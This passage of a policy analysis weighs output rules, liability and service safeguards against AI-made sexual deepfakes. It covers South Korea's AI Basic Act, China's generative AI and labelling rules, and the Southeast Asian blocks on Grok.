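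In Shavell's model, combining liability with safety regulation is usually best. The safety standard can then be less demanding, because liability makes the riskiest companies do more than it requires. This combination suits a large company such as X, which has money and is easy for regulators to find. If offenders almost never pay damages, regulation alone is better in the model. But that result assumes that everyone has to meet the standard before starting, and nobody can check a person who runs a downloaded AI model at home. Neither lawsuits nor safety standards work well against such a person, so governments have to rely mainly on criminal law.

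### The case for regulating outputs

A court trying someone for sharing a sexual deepfake needs to know what the picture shows, who shared it and whether the person depicted consented, but it doesn't need to examine the model. This helps because AI companies often reveal little. X, for example, refused even a request for research data about Grok's public replies.

Output rules also apply whichever tool the offender used, including a downloadable model that has no operator to regulate. They can outlast changes in technology, but only if lawmakers draft them broadly. Taiwan's phrase "other technology" is safer than the Korean wording, which is written for edits to an existing picture.

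The best argument for regulating outputs is that it does not restrict lawful uses. In a newsletter on Korean law, the law firm Shin & Kim gives the example of software that makes actors look younger in films. A ban on tools that realistically alter faces would stop film companies from using it, but an offence that depends on consent would not. Uniform standards have the same problem in Shavell's model, where they are too strict for low-risk companies and too lax for dangerous ones.

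This advantage shrinks when an offence doesn't require a victim, as in the Korean bill on images of invented people that Jung described. Such a law could punish someone for an image that violates nobody's consent.

In guidelines of November 2025, India's government endorsed regulating uses of AI, saying its approach was "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". Three months later, after the Grok scandal, its new rules required companies that offer image tools to take technical measures against illegal images. This duty applies to services and not models, so it fits the guidelines, but it also means India did not think punishing users was enough.

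### The case against relying on them

Rules on outputs usually take effect after the harm. A victim may need help removing copies for years, whereas a filter that stops the image from being made spares her this.

Enforcement costs also grow with the number of offenders. South Korean police apprehended 3,557 people in their 2025 crackdown on online sexual crime, according to Jung. For each suspect, police may have to search a phone, conduct an interview and prepare a file for prosecutors. If better tools double the number of offenders, police have to do twice the work to solve the same share of cases. A filter on a hosted chatbot costs more to run as use grows, but filtering a request costs far less than a police investigation.

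Supporters of output rules can reply that a few people make a large share of the images, as on Grok, so a few arrests could prevent a lot of abuse. That works less well in schools, where many pupils may each make only a few images.

Many offenders are also hard to punish because they are teenagers or live abroad. Regulating a service in advance can protect a girl from a classmate without giving him a criminal record, and it works even if nobody identifies him. But regulators may also be unable to enforce the rules against a small nudify company abroad.

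### What safeguards on models and services can add

A developer can remove sexual pictures from a model's training data. The operator of a hosted tool can block requests and check each picture before the user sees it. Sites that distribute downloadable models can delete those built to depict real people.

Refusals have the widest immediate effect, because one change to a hosted tool applies to all its users. X's main limits on Grok, for example, applied worldwide. They still let many sexual images through, but a company that tried harder might block many more.

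Filtering sexual pictures out of the training data makes a model worse at drawing them, so there is less for a refusal to block. But filtering can also remove lawful material such as art and medical images. Its effect is not permanent in a downloadable model, because other people can train the model further. Hawkins and colleagues' count of variants built to depict real people suggests that many users are willing to do this. Others can also download and use a variant that one person has trained.

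Hosting rules target the sites where people download model variants. The variants averaged about 430 downloads each, so deleting one early could prevent hundreds of downloads. Enforcement is weak, however. The variants were available even though the hosts' terms already banned them, and eSafety can press hosts only over images of children.

None of these measures can change a model that is already on someone's computer. The developer can't update it, see what people ask it for or take it back. Most of the images in *From Celebrities to Anyone* came from openly available models, so this limit affects a large part of the problem. The models people already have can cause serious harm, so rules on future models would come too late to stop this abuse. Those rules could still slow improvements, for example in realistic video.

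Rules on services can also use outputs as evidence. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, a consultation paper that preceded the new Act, proposed that companies would not be liable for individual harmful items, but that frequent ones could be evidence of a breach. For example, it said companies offering AI tools should prevent images of people "'nudified' without their consent". A regulator could then judge a chatbot by a sample of its outputs, much as the study of Grok did, and let the company decide how to fix it. This approach uses the company's knowledge, but it still works only if the regulator can reach the company.

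### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first fully implemented law to apply one set of AI rules across all sectors, and points out that it bans no uses of AI, unlike the European Union's AI Act.

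The Act's duties on synthetic images concern labels. If a company's AI produces sound, images or video that are hard to tell from real ones, the company must make clear to users that AI made them. Shin & Kim explains that when a user downloads or shares such a file, a label that only software can read is not enough. A video normally needs a visible notice throughout, though artistic works have more freedom.

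None of the Act's duties are specific to sexual content. A service could therefore meet the labelling duty by marking a fake nude of a real woman "AI-generated", even though the label would do little for her and the user who ordered the image had committed a crime. Park adds that the Act does not cover end users, who make most deepfakes. Korea's sexual crimes law does cover them, so this gap matters less for sexual images than for other kinds of deepfake.

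Two other parts of the Act could matter more. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must manage its risks and arrange human oversight. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten high-impact areas, including energy, medical devices, hiring and student assessment. Image generation is not among them, but the government can add, by decree, other areas that significantly affect safety or basic rights.

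Even that might not help victims much. Park mainly criticizes the Act because it mostly requires companies to protect "users", the people who receive the AI product, and not the people it affects. With a nudify service, the user is the customer who uploads the photo, and the woman in the photo is only an affected person. The Act does ask companies to try to assess the effects of high-impact AI on people's fundamental rights, but Park notes that they face no fine if they don't.

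The Act's safety duties apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if they also use state-of-the-art technology and could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks and monitor accidents. Park cites estimates that put one version of Grok above the threshold, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The duties might apply to xAI, though it is unclear whether officials would treat sexual images as the kind of risk the Act covers. An image model small enough to run on a home computer would almost certainly fall far below the threshold.

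The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach or suspend a service, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For the first year, the ministry is investigating only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. The Act also applies to foreign companies that affect people in South Korea, but they need a local representative only if they pass a threshold such as 1 million Korean users or have previously been fined under the Act. A small nudify service abroad might never have to appoint one.

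The Act does not require social networks and streaming services to label AI-made images just because they carry them. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, critics called this a gap and argued for a separate law, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026). Shin & Kim notes that the Act does not penalise people outside the AI industry who remove a label. According to Digital Today, an earlier bill would have made it a crime to damage or forge labels, with penalties including fines of up to 20 million won.

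Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would make developers add labels that software can read and make services add labels that people can see. None of the bills in that article would require a service to refuse to make sexual images of real people. A separate proposal from June, reported by ZDNet Korea, would strengthen the duties of AI services to design their products safely for children.

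### China's rules for AI services

China regulates sexual content from AI services more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, apply to services offered to the public and deal mainly with the safety and security of content, as Zou and Zhang explain. The measures prohibit providers and users from generating obscene or pornographic material and from infringing other people's rights to their likeness, reputation and privacy. Under rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent.

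The ban on pornography applies regardless of consent, so a service can't lawfully make a sexual image even of a willing adult. This makes enforcement simpler, because officials don't have to find the person in the picture. It also restricts more lawful expression than most democracies would accept. The consent rule is more relevant to other countries because it targets the act that harms victims. But it only requires services to prompt users about consent, and a user who wants to humiliate someone can ignore the prompt.

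China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add labels that people can see or hear, plus hidden ones in the file's metadata. Linklaters' *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development* explains that the hidden label identifies the provider and gives the content a number. Like India's identifiers, hidden labels help investigators only if the service complies.

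Unlike the Korean Act, the measures also cover those who distribute the tools and their outputs. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) says that app stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labelling materials before listing it. The measures also place duties on users who publish AI-made content.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they require on sexual images |
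|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2026 | Companies that develop or offer AI | Nothing specific; a realistic fake needs a label |
| China's deep synthesis rules, 2023 | Services that edit faces or voices, among others | Prompt users to get the consent of the person shown |
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Public AI services and their users | No obscene images; no infringement of likeness, reputation or privacy |
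| China's labelling measures, 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Nothing specific; AI-made content needs labels |

China also enforces its rules against tools. In April 2025 its internet regulator began a three-month campaign against AI misuse, including face-swapping, voice imitation and missing labels. Our Today reported that by June the regulator had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and about 3,700 accounts and removed over 960,000 items. It acted against almost as many products as accounts, while most countries in the region have acted against only a few tools. However, the figures cover every kind of AI misuse and don't measure how much abuse remained.

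These rules have not stopped AI-made sexual images. Zhang reported in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* that on 30 August 2025, two days before the labelling measures took effect, the billiards player Wang Sinuo condemned AI-made pornographic videos that appeared to show her. The bans on obscene material and on misusing someone's likeness had been in force for two years. One case can't show how often these bans work, but rules on public services don't reach every tool.

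### Do the lessons apply to other AI risks?

Output rules suit harms in which investigators can identify a victim and something the AI produced. In fraud with a cloned voice, for example, the victim knows that money is missing and may have a recording of the call. The law can punish the fraudster without deciding how voice models should work.

Bias in hiring software fits less well. Park gives the example of a company that buys a hiring tool from a reseller to assess applicants. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and bias may show up only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Shavell makes a similar point about health and environmental risks, where victims may not sue because the harm is hard to trace or spread across many people. Testing the software in advance, or auditing its decisions, makes more sense than waiting for complaints.

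Liability is a weak deterrent for very large harms, even if everyone knows who is responsible. If an AI company worth $1 billion contributes to a cyberattack that costs $20 billion, it can lose at most 5% of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the attack. If people die, no removal notice or payment can bring them back. Lawmakers in the region already treat such risks differently. One of the Korean bills that 안 describes would let the government designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety, and Japan's planned penalties concern cyberattacks.

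Governments can also correct output rules after mistakes, but only if the mistakes are survivable. South Korea closed the gaps in its 2020 offence in 2024. The delay harmed victims, but the country could still learn from it. A government can't plan to learn the same way from an attack with an AI-designed weapon.

Output rules don't work perfectly for sexual deepfakes either, because many victims never learn that an image exists, and a deleted image may survive on someone's phone. If the rules work imperfectly for a harm this visible, they will probably work worse for less visible ones.

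The evidence on downloadable models may apply more widely than the evidence on criminal penalties. Safeguards that people can remove from an image model may also fail on other downloadable models, though filtering may work better for rare technical knowledge than for pictures of naked bodies. A late rule on models can still be worth having for sexual images, but if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, developers and regulators would have to assess the danger before release, because they couldn't recall the copies.

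### Do the Grok blocks offer a regional model?

The Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* argues that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines moved from late adopters of AI rules to early movers when they blocked Grok in January 2026. On this view, "meaningful AI regulation need not wait for comprehensive frameworks", because governments can use existing laws against a clear harm.

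The article suggests that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, could follow the blocks with shared principles on sexual deepfakes and child protection. ASEAN already has a declaration on protecting children from online abuse. Under the proposed principles, companies offering high-risk tools would assess their risks, design image tools safely, remove harmful material quickly and talk to regulators before entering a market. A common standard would make it harder for a company to offer weaker protection in countries whose regulators have less capacity.

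The blocks support part of this argument. Three governments acted within days, without new laws, against a company much larger than any nudify service. They also went beyond regulating outputs by demanding that X change the tool itself, not only delete its images.

The Grok blocks are much weaker evidence of a regional model. They lasted at most 22 days and concerned one company. The three governments accepted different promises, had no shared test of whether Grok had become safe, and did not extend the same demands to other chatbots as part of the action. The Lowy Institute's article acknowledges that the blocks might prove a one-off and that separate national bans could protect people unevenly.

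A regional approach would need terms that also apply to the next company. Governments could agree on how to sample a chatbot's images, what share of harmful images is too high, and who checks the results before they restore access. Even a modest ASEAN agreement on these points would give a small regulator more bargaining power than it has alone.
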